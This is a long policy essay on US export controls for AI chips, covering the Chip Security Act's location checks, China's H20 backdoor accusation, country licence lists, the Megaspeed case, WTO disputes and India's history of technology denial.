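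*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the American advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, puts the precision of location checks at about 50 miles (80 km). A signal would travel that distance and back in about 0.5 milliseconds at the speed of light, or 0.8 through fibre, so every data centre would need a landmark server fairly close by.

The reply contains a signed number and enough information to identify the chip. It includes no part of the model or the data, and it is the same kind of reply whether the chip is predicting the weather or designing a missile. But thousands of replies from one building would show roughly how many chips a company has there and whether they are switched on. An agency that collected replies from everywhere could therefore map the world's exported computing power.

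### What the Chip Security Act would require

AGORA's *Chip Security Act* (2025), an archived copy of the May 2025 House bill, made location verification a condition of export. Later drafts are looser. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the bill's lead sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered for the House defence bill in late June, would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data centre chips.

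Signal-delay checks are one such mechanism. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would also count. So would regular attestations that every chip is accounted for, made by an American company that keeps control of the chips or by another firm the department considers reliable. The department could accept other methods and set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company in Johor might therefore only have to submit attestations, while a nearby Malaysian competitor had to undergo location checks. The requirements would not apply to chips in the United States.

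The bill's enforcement passage matters most to the surveillance charge. Under it, the Secretary of Commerce "may" keep a record of the location and current end user of each exported product, and may demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or distributing it. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate for an earlier committee version, notes that even companies that don't need a licence would have to answer such requests. It estimates that BIS would need ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Ten people could maintain and search a database, but they are far too few to watch chips around the world continuously.

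Supporters often point to the clause on remote shut-down functions, or kill switches, and CAIS Action Fund claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. Under the June wording, which is weaker, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch, or one that meaningfully undermines its cybersecurity. The bill therefore doesn't order the department to require a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid the department from doing so under other powers, and a neighbouring clause leaves its other enforcement powers intact.

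The bill would also let the department expand the checks. Two years after enactment, and annually for three years after that, the department would study stronger mechanisms, including methods to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. It could then require those it found appropriate. Preventing unauthorised use could involve much more than knowing where a chip is. But the department would also have to study whether each method might introduce new vulnerabilities, and give priority to reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity.

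The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026. The sponsors then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence law that Congress nearly always passes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in mid-July that a package of amendments to the Senate's version would include it. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July while the Senate remained stalled, according to MeriTalk.

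In November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip measures "slated for possible inclusion" in the defence act, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that Congress was more likely to act after news that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Rehman expected the defence act's final text in December (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act had not become law.

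### The H20 summons

China made its accusation well before any such requirement existed. In April 2025 the United States stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, with a TPP of about 2,400, half the main American threshold. In July it agreed to allow sales again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" security risks in the H20 and to submit documents. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system.

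The regulator publicly gave two reasons. It said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. The first claim was true, since the Chip Security Act was already before Congress, but the bill showed only what its sponsors wanted in future chips. The second claim was about what was possible, and the regulator published no test results and identified no component or code in the H20 that would track the chip or shut it down.

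Nvidia denied the accusation the same day, saying its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial in which he also opposed the American proposals, arguing that kill switches and backdoors would help hackers.

Outsiders can't fully check either side's claims, because they can't read all of the software that controls the chip, and a state that found a real backdoor might keep its methods secret. Still, a regulator with proof would have had good reason to publish at least some of it, since publishing it would have badly damaged Nvidia around the world. The accusation about the H20 therefore remains unsupported.

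Chinese officials still acted on the security concern. Bloomberg reported in August that they had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and had asked some firms to justify their orders. In September, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Both steps also helped Chinese chipmakers, so officials may have been worried about security, trying to help those companies, or both.

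After Reuters reported on the hidden trackers, Xinhua, the state news agency, wrote in a commentary that August that the practice exposed the "instincts of a surveillance empire". It now had stronger evidence to cite, since the tracking programme was real if Reuters's sources were right. But the commentary treated trackers in a few suspect shipments as evidence about American chips in general, and devices that investigators hide in the packaging are very weak evidence of what Nvidia builds into its processors.

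### The Clipper chip and the Snowden disclosures

Many people outside China also find the charge believable, largely because of two episodes in American history.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to the calls. Civil liberties groups and much of the industry objected, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose calls the US government could decrypt. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw. The government gave up the plan within a few years.

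CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks are fundamentally different from the Clipper chip. They need no new hardware, they can't read the contents of a computation, and companies would run them openly, whereas the Clipper's algorithm was secret. The technical distinctions are right. The precedent matters mainly as evidence about governments, since Washington once wanted chipmakers to build in access for the state and thought customers would accept it.

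The documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave to journalists in 2013 are more damaging because they describe real programmes. Under one of them, PRISM, the NSA used legal orders to obtain foreigners' communications from American internet companies. An NSA document from 2010, published in 2014, described staff intercepting servers and routers on their way to targets abroad, installing "beacon implants" and sending the equipment on as if it were an ordinary delivery.

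Buyers can easily see a resemblance between the NSA's implants and the trackers of 2025, although the implants gave the agency access to networks and the trackers apparently gave only a position. Cisco, whose equipment appeared in a published photograph of such an operation, complained to President Obama. The company had already reported a sharp fall in Chinese orders in late 2013, which some analysts linked to the first disclosures. Given this history, it is reasonable for a buyer to consider the possibility of tampering, and an official denial will carry less weight than it would have before 2013, though none of this is evidence about the H20.

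### Whether it helps that companies hold the data

The bill's defenders answer the charge of surveillance mainly by pointing to who would hold the data. According to CAIS Action Fund, the location results would go to companies, with no live feed to the government, and companies would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

CAIS Action Fund was defending an earlier version of the bill, and the June 2026 text does not guarantee this arrangement. The department may keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, and may demand the information to fill it, so it doesn't need a live feed to track chips. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a way to help regulators determine where chips are. That is a reasonable aim for export enforcement, but it means the state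 is one of the intended users of the data. PRISM also showed that the American government can obtain information held by American companies.

Defenders add that operators already collect more revealing data than a rough location. Operators monitor each chip's power use and temperature, and CAIS Action Fund notes that power patterns could reveal when a company trains its models. This is a good argument against treating location as uniquely sensitive, but it is less likely to reassure foreign customers, who may conclude that the existing data is a problem too.

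The weakest of the chipmakers' objections to the bill is that the technology can't work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, though never in writing, that they could implement the mandates, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). CAIS Action Fund also mentions working prototypes on H100s. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in.

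The security objection is more serious. Every new function adds code that could contain flaws, and the landmark servers and signing keys would need protection for years. A central record of where the world's exported AI chips are and who uses them would also be a target for every capable intelligence service. In 2024 hackers whom American officials linked to China got into systems that US telephone companies used for court-ordered wiretaps, so a foreign government apparently benefited from systems meant to serve the American one.

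The risk a location check adds depends on its design. Modern Nvidia chips can already prove their identity and configuration to a remote computer, so sending a signed reply to a landmark server would be a modest extension. Nvidia can also change a chip's behaviour through software updates, which a suspicious buyer has to trust whether or not Congress passes the bill. A simple check probably adds little risk, but a remote shut-down function would be much more dangerous, because an attacker who gained control of it could disable whole data centres.

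The industry also fears losing customers' trust. CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". This distinction is sensible, but it depends on the user's control. A data centre controls optional software that it installs to manage its machines, but its control is much less clear once the US government requires the same software as a condition of export.

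Buyers might accept that loss of control if they got something in return. CAIS Action Fund argues that reliable checks would let the United States sell more chips to trusted countries. Under the June text, the Commerce Department would consider looser controls for chips with such checks, but it would not have to loosen any. Some researchers propose methods that would confirm compliance while disclosing less about the user.

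Other critics think the proposed checks are too lenient. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects to the bill's reference to "periodic" inspections. Rehman wants them to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. Such visits would catch more smuggling, but they would also make the surveillance complaint harder to answer, because an operator would have less chance to shield other customers' affairs from the inspector.

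### Present practice and possible misuse

The surveillance charge is strongest against things the United States already does. American officials reportedly track some shipments in secret, and they collect the names of certain remote users and send officers into foreign companies' premises. This is intelligence-gathering in the ordinary sense, even when the aim is to stop smuggling. It is also limited in scope. Trackers go into suspect shipments, reports cover particular customers, and none of these measures is known to reveal what a model contains or what users ask it to do.

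No public evidence supports the accusation that American chips already spy on their users or that Washington can switch them off. The Chip Security Act would not by itself make either possible. The kind of location check its supporters describe would reveal less about a company's work than a good customer list does.

Misuse of the proposed record is a more realistic worry than spying on workloads. The June text carries over export law's confidentiality rules, which mainly protect companies from public disclosure, but it doesn't limit the record's use to export enforcement. If Congress passed it in that form, the Commerce Department could build a map of foreign computing power, which intelligence agencies would obviously want to see. Misusing the record would take a few administrative decisions and no new technology, while spying on workloads would require new software on the chips. Outside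 researchers might discover that software, and it could cost Nvidia much of its foreign business.

These two dangers need different remedies. Publishing the code for location checks would let a data centre in Johor see what its chips send, and independent laboratories could test whether the code does anything besides check location. Neither step would limit who in Washington reads the results, but Congress could do so by restricting use of the record to export enforcement and requiring the department to delete old entries.

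## Unequal country lists and the charge of discrimination

Limits on how the Commerce Department uses its records would protect a Malaysian-owned data centre and an American-owned one in the same town equally. But the Malaysian company might still complain that it needs a US licence for chips its American neighbour can order without one. The difference comes from the country lists the United States uses for AI chips. It has drawn up two since January 2025, based on different principles.

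### The three tiers of January 2025

US export regulations have sorted countries into groups for decades. Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. Group D:4 contains countries that US officials are concerned about because of missile technology, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Whether a sale needs a licence depends on both the product and the destination. The October 2023 controls required a licence to export advanced chips to these two groups and a third, D:1, but not to most other countries.

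The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted the whole world into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | What buyers there could get |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan | No numerical cap for companies based there |
| Second | Around 150, including Singapore, Malaysia, Brazil, India, Poland, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the UAE | 790,000,000 TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with exceptions |
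| Third | About two dozen, including China, Russia and Iran | Almost nothing, since officials would normally refuse a licence |

The cap had important exceptions. The small yearly orders that the rule exempted did not count towards it. A government that reached an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security could double its country's allowance. A company from a second-tier country could apply for its own approval and, if approved, install the equivalent of up to 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2027.

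Companies from first-tier countries could seek a broader approval to build in most of the world. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in first-tier countries and could put no more than 7% in any one second-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

The list put ten European Union members in the first tier and seventeen in the second. Two European commissioners objected publicly on the day of the announcement. Goods move freely inside the EU, so it was hard to see how Washington could cap chips in Poland but not in Germany. Poland is also an American ally in NATO.

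The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies would have had to comply.

### Five countries in November 2026

The new rule has no tiers or caps. It controls remote access and requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes these countries as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Officials review applications case by case, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026), a Japanese news report.

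The requirement doesn't apply to chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. In exchange, BIS gets regular reports. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, an article on a Brazilian technology site, says the reports are monthly and must identify the equipment, its processing power, the quantities, the recipients and the other parties to the deal.

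### Two data centres in Johor

Suppose two companies want to install 20,000 H100s each in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Their buildings, guards and software are identical, and neither has Chinese-owned customers. The only difference is that one company's parent is in Seattle and the other's is in Kuala Lumpur.

| | American-owned | Malaysian-owned |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Could build with the broad approval if it had about 286,000 H100s or more worldwide | Would use 40% of Malaysia's three-year allowance, unless it won approval of its own |
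| Five-country requirement | No licence, but monthly reports | A licence, case by case |
| Later rental of 800 of the chips to a Chinese-owned firm | A licence | A licence |

Twenty thousand H100s have a total TPP of 316,800,000, which is 40% of Malaysia's cap of 790,000,000 under the Diffusion Rule. For the American company, 20,000 H100s had to be no more than 7% of all the computing power it owned. Only a few companies were that large, so a small American cloud company might have had to share Malaysia's allowance with local firms.

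The November 2026 rule gives more weight to American ownership than the Diffusion Rule did. A small American company now gets the same exemption as a large one, while a German or Japanese company in Johor needs a licence, just as a Malaysian one does. Under the Diffusion Rule, a German cloud company could have applied for the same broad approval as an American one.

A licence requirement creates uncertainty as well as paperwork. Officials can refuse a licence, delay it or attach conditions, and a bank lending for a data centre has to consider all three. A customer choosing between the two data centres might well prefer the one that doesn't need US approval for its next order of chips.

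A reasonable argument for the exemption is that ownership affects how easily the United States can punish diversion, even when the buildings are identical. If chips disappear from the American-owned building, US prosecutors can demand the parent company's records, question its executives and fine it. They would need Malaysia's help to do the same to a parent company in Kuala Lumpur.

But American ownership is only a rough guide to honesty. The two criminal cases described earlier involve a co-founder of an American server maker, who denies the charges, and a man arrested in California. BIS could have offered the exemption to any operator that filed the same monthly reports and accepted regular audits. That would have let a Malaysian company with a clean record earn the treatment that its American-owned neighbour gets automatically.

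### A test of unjust discrimination

Export controls always distinguish between buyers, so the objectors need to show that a particular distinction is unjust. Four questions help to decide this:

- Does the rule treat like conduct alike?
- Does any difference in treatment follow evidence of risk?
- Does the state that makes the rule also bind itself?
- Is there a known way off the list?

A rule could do badly on one of the four and still be defensible. For example, a government that has just found a smuggling network in one country can reasonably act there before working out how the country might get off the list. But a rule that does badly on all four is hard to describe as anything but favouritism.

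The Diffusion Rule treated the same conduct differently in Germany and Poland. It also gave very different countries the same basic cap, such as Brazil, with more than 210 million people, and Malta, with about half a million. The tiers matched the risk of diversion only loosely. Most first-tier governments had strict export controls of their own, but the second tier mixed countries where smuggling was a known problem with countries where it wasn't.

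The United States did restrict its own companies by making them keep half their computing power at home, but this protected the American lead, and no cap applied to chips inside the United States. The rule did best on the last question, because a second-tier government knew that an agreement would double its allowance, and a company could apply for approval, although Washington decided which countries moved up to the first tier.

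The Johor example is evidence that the November 2026 requirement does not treat similar countries alike. Whether the country list is based on evidence of risk depends largely on a company called Megaspeed.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a cloud company based in Singapore and formerly a large customer of Nvidia. Ang reports allegations that it funnelled more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls.

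US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, and Nvidia stopped selling to it the following month, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). American and Singaporean officials also jointly inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then the chief executive.

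Indonesian officials later raided the company's Indonesian subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. They found unused server racks with no GPUs, which suggested that nobody had installed the chips there. Malaysia is also investigating the company's Malaysian unit.

Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reported on 17 November that the Justice Department is leading the investigation. On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. Three of the seven are listed under Singapore, three under Malaysia and one under Thailand. They now need a licence for anything covered by US export law, and officials will normally refuse it.

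This is considerable evidence, but no court has tested it. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), a blog post on the listing, points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any had occurred. Empty racks in Indonesia show that the chips weren't where they should have been, but not where they went.

The case arguably supports a list of companies better than a list of countries. If the problem is Megaspeed, BIS can blacklist Megaspeed and leave other Malaysian companies alone. A company also has a better chance than a country of getting off a list. The Entity List has a formal procedure in which an interagency committee adds companies by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. In August 2026 BIS removed a Turkish company from it, as 日本時事新聞 notes.

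The addresses in the Megaspeed listing suggest why BIS might want both a blacklist and a licence requirement for the whole country. Two of the Malaysian companies share three addresses, including unit B0342 in a commercial complex in Johor. The third Malaysian company has unit B0341. Shared addresses don't prove a conspiracy, but registering another company in the next unit is cheap, and BIS can't blacklist a company it doesn't know about. Under a country-wide licence requirement, officials have to look at an unknown buyer before the chips leave. This is the strongest argument for a country list, and it applies wherever smugglers have been setting up such companies.

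In February 2025 Singapore's own prosecutors charged three men with fraud over the supply of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. BIS said in May 2025 that it planned extra licensing for Malaysia and Thailand because of known cases of diversion. The evidence of diversion is therefore fairly good for Singapore and Malaysia and thinner for Thailand and Indonesia.

Washington's handling of the Megaspeed case makes it harder to believe that risk alone determines who gets listed. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department halted its investigation after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened. The five-country requirement and the blacklisting both came within weeks after news about Alice Huang's relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, more than two years after BIS first had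 reason to act.

The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the United States has held off blacklisting more than 100 other companies that officials flagged as security risks, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. If companies in China can stay off a list for diplomatic reasons, a small company in Johor may reasonably wonder whether it is on one because Malaysia has less influence.

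### Brazil's listing

Brazil is the only Latin American country on the list (Lucas 2026, *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA*). None of the seven blacklisted companies is in Brazil, and neither of the American criminal cases involves the country. Queiroz finds that BIS named no Brazilian company and gave no evidence of any specific diversion in Brazil, and concludes that the listing is preventive.

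*Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (The Brazilian Report, 2026) suggests that the most likely explanation is a large data centre planned in the north-eastern port of Pecém for TikTok, the video app that the Chinese company ByteDance created. This is a guess, and it doesn't fit the official reason, secret diversion, very well. A data centre that openly serves a Chinese company is a different problem, and the controls on Chinese companies' foreign offices and on large rentals already cover it.

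BIS may have intelligence about smuggling through Brazil that it can't publish. Governments often act on secret evidence, and disclosing it too early could ruin an investigation. But a country can't answer evidence it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether the evidence exists. BIS could have given a general account, such as the number of suspicious shipments, without naming a source.

Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported that President Lula's government was assessing the effects of the US restriction on chip imports. Queiroz worries about a public supercomputer project worth about 1 billion reais, which might need thousands of advanced chips. The licence requirement makes no exception for public institutions, so Brazil could approve the budget and choose a supplier, then have to wait for a US licence. An American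 company building a private data centre in Brazil would not need this licence.

### American restraint and the way off the list

The licence requirements in the November 2026 rule apply to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, but not to chips that stay in the United States. A Chinese-owned company that needs a licence under the rule to rent 800 H100s in Osaka therefore appears not to need one to rent them in Virginia, though other American laws may restrict it. The US government can monitor a data centre in Virginia more easily, and a defender could cite this to justify the difference. But that argument rests on American convenience, and a government with similar power over data centres on its own soil could make it too.

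The Bureau of Industry and Security also does not explain in its summary of the rule how a country can get off the list. The threats against countries that tolerate evasion suggest that strict enforcement would help, but a government has no target to meet and no review date.

| Question | AI Diffusion Rule | Five-country requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Does it treat like conduct alike? | Not in Germany and Poland, but American and German companies could seek the same approval | Not when one owner is American and the other isn't |
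| Does the difference follow evidence of risk? | Loosely | Fairly well for Singapore and Malaysia, less for Thailand and Indonesia, not on public evidence for Brazil |
| Does the United States bind itself? | Only by limiting how much its companies could build abroad | No |
| Is there a known way off? | Partly, through agreements and company approvals | None in the summary |

The new requirement is narrower than the Diffusion Rule would have been, affecting far fewer countries, and it is better supported by evidence for four of its five countries. But it gives foreign companies less chance to earn equal treatment. BIS could fix this fairly easily by reviewing the country list every year, publishing criteria for removing countries from it, and opening the exemption to any company that met the reporting conditions.

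### What the listed governments said

Governments in South-East Asia have mostly asked for details and promised to cooperate. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said on 17 November that the government would work to ensure that legitimate businesses kept "trusted access" to critical AI infrastructure (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). The phrase implies that some buyers deserve less trust and that Washington should judge companies individually.

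Singapore also complains about enforcement. Its home affairs ministry said that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving Super Micro. If that is right, the United States has listed Singapore because of the risk of diversion while giving limited help to the Singaporean officials investigating diversion. US officials may have had reasons for this, such as protecting a criminal case.

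Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to comply with the US chip rules. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that he thought the rules would give investors "clear direction". But he also said Malaysia had not yet received evidence that tenants of its data centres had re-exported chips in violation of US rules, and that "we cannot simply accuse". Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that his ministry planned to notify all 117 approved data centre projects once the US government had officially communicated the requirements.

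In his statement to parliament on 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies could be exported only to the United States. He refused to extend this condition to companies from other countries, and he refused any condition that would stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The headline of The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) misleadingly suggests that he accepted the November rule.

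Those remarks are about chips leaving Malaysian factories, while the five-country requirement applies to chips entering Malaysian data centres. Anwar neither accepted nor rejected that requirement in the quoted remarks, and the report says only that he had concerns about the restrictions involving overseas data centres. He also said that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. He was discussing conditions on American investment, but a government that takes this view is unlikely to protest loudly about a licence.

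Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the country was "prepared" for the rule and did not want to become a hub for sending American goods on to China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its effects.

None of these governments called the list discriminatory in the statements above, which weakens China's claim to speak for the region. But their mild responses are weak evidence that they consider the list fair. Johari's ministry oversees a data centre industry that has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, and most of it depends on chips that Washington can withhold.

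### The Gulf bargain

The UAE and Saudi Arabia instead negotiated security conditions in exchange for chips. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, had worried American officials because of its ties to China. It agreed to remove Chinese equipment and accept security commitments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced plans for a very large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, to guard against diversion and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home.

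In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to strict security and reporting requirements. Even at the older B200's rating of about 36,000 TPP per chip, 35,000 chips come to 1.26 billion TPP, well above the basic allowance that the Diffusion Rule would have given the whole UAE for three years.

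The Gulf states are formally no better off than Malaysia. They are in group D:4, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule restored the licence requirements for that group. But the conditions for sales to them are known, and the US government has publicly committed itself to those sales. Singapore has asked for trusted access but has no comparable arrangement under the new rule.

Supporters of the controls can point to the chip deals with Gulf states as evidence that the United States will supply countries that aren't close allies if they reduce the risk. Security checks, customer screening and regular reports are sensible conditions, and a country that accepts them has a fair claim to more chips than one that doesn't. The deals therefore count against the view that Washington simply wants to keep advanced AI out of the Global South.

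The investment promises are harder to justify on security grounds, because financing a data centre in Texas does nothing to stop a chip in Abu Dhabi from reaching China. If such promises helped to win the licences, the United States was selling access as well as managing risk. Brazil and Indonesia can't match the Gulf's sovereign wealth funds, but a public standard that included only the security conditions would be open to all these countries.

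### China's complaint at the World Trade Organization

China took its own charge of discrimination to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in case DS615, filed on 12 December 2022, two months after the first broad chip controls. A complaint begins with a request for consultations, and if these fail, the complaining state can ask for a panel of experts to rule. The United States agreed to consult but said the WTO could not review or resolve questions of national security. No panel has ruled on the case.

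China relies partly on the most-favoured-nation rule in Article I of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Under this rule, a member that gives an advantage to a product going to one country must give the same advantage to like products going to every other member. The rule covers export formalities as well as tariffs, so if an American company can send an H100 to Japan without a licence, on the face of it the company should be able to send one to China on the same terms. China also cites Article XI, which generally prohibits export restrictions other than duties and taxes.

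The same reasoning would help Malaysia or Brazil, since a chip going to Malaysia now needs a licence that a chip going to the Philippines doesn't. It would be less useful for the two data centres in Johor, because both sets of chips are going to Malaysia and Article I compares destination countries rather than the owners of buildings. The most-favoured-nation rule therefore fits least well with the part of the November 2026 rule that most clearly favours Americans.

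The American defence is the security exception in GATT Article XXI, which lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances. Two of these might apply to chips. One is trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and the other is a time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

The United States has long held that each country judges for itself whether the WTO's national security exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019, a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia ruled that it could review whether an emergency existed, though it left the choice of measures largely to the state concerned. Three days before China filed its chip complaint, panels rejected the US use of the exception to defend steel and aluminium tariffs.

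The United States would have a better case on chips than it had on steel, because AI chips have obvious military uses and some buyers in China may supply the armed forces. But the controls also cover purely commercial buyers. Claiming an emergency in relations with China would be awkward while the United States licenses H200 sales there, and claiming one in relations with Brazil would be far more awkward.

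Even a clear victory at the WTO would probably change little. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States has blocked appointments. A state that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from taking legal force by appealing it, as the United States did after the steel decisions.

As a more modest option, the listed countries could submit public comments on the November 2026 rule, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027. Brazil could ask for the evidence behind its listing, and Malaysia could ask BIS to extend the American exemption to any operator that files the same reports.

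## India and the charge of technology denial

India, which is not one of the five listed countries, has been arguing with the United States about export controls for longer than any of them. Since the 1970s Washington has cut off fuel for Indian reactors, supervised an Indian supercomputer and blacklisted Indian laboratories. Indians call this "technology denial" and still use the word "denial" when they discuss AI chips. In 2008, however, the United States persuaded the world's nuclear suppliers to make an exception for India that they have made for no other country.

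### The suppliers' group and the Tarapur reactors

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. India had not joined the NPT, so the treaty did not forbid the test. Canada, however, considered the test a breach of India's promise to use the reactor peacefully. That September a committee of NPT members published a list of goods they would export only under safeguards. From 1975 a wider set of suppliers met in London and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

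Siddhartha (1996), in *Regimes of Denial and our Required Responses to Them*, a set of slides for Indian industrialists, matches each new restriction to an Indian advance. As India's heavy-water plants began operating in the late 1970s, the group added heavy-water equipment to its list. By 1993 the group demanded safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, a condition India refused. The dates are roughly right, but India was not the only target, and Siddhartha concedes that Iraq's secret weapons programme also prompted the rules of the early 1990s.

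The dispute over Tarapur, near Bombay, was about a contract. The United States had agreed to supply enriched uranium until 1993 for two American reactors that began commercial operation there in October 1969. In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which required buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities and gave existing customers two years to comply. That June, according to ThePrint, President Carter promised to make every effort "consistent with American law" to keep the fuel coming, but the law soon made that promise almost worthless. Business India (1993) reported that American fuel stopped from 1983, ten years early, and that an embargo on spare parts led to the reactors being downgraded from 210 to 160 megawatts. France took over the fuel supply.

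The United States had a serious reason for concern. *Tarapur*, a 1984 brief by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, describes India's claim that from 1993 it could use plutonium from the spent fuel for any purpose, including weapons. The brief argues that the United States had a right to stop India from extracting the plutonium. But India's grievance does not depend on who was right about that, because India had built a power station relying on a thirty-year promise and Congress changed the terms halfway through. The Osaka company that bought chips in 2024 could make a similar complaint.

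### A supercomputer for the monsoon

In the mid-1980s India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The best machines came from the American company Cray Research. Such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful ones took more than 150, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* (December 1986). A supercomputer like this could also help design nuclear weapons and break codes. Some American officials feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier.

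India considered buying a Japanese supercomputer, but Japan also controlled supercomputer exports. Washington had negotiated a "Supercomputer Safeguard Plan" in 1984, and Japan had created a similar system, according to Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998). American manufacturers complained that Japan enforced its rules less strictly.

American and Indian negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986. The following March, President Reagan wrote to Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi that the agreement was a satisfactory basis for a sale (National Security Archive, 1987). India had asked for the two-processor X-MP/24, but the United States offered the single-processor X-MP/14. N. Seshagiri, who led computer development for the Indian government, had already said that India would not pull American cast-offs out of "the garbage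 pit".

India still accepted the smaller machine. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported in October 1987 that the American ambassador and India's foreign secretary had signed one agreement on the $20 million sale and another on future computer exports. In a letter that month, Gandhi hoped that the model would be "upgraded quickly" (National Security Archive, 1987). A minister told parliament in November that the X-MP/24 was "not considered releasable", but that the smaller model met India's needs and used identical processors (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A*, 1987). India's weather forecasting centre, NCMRWF, dates the machine's dedication to 25 March 1989.

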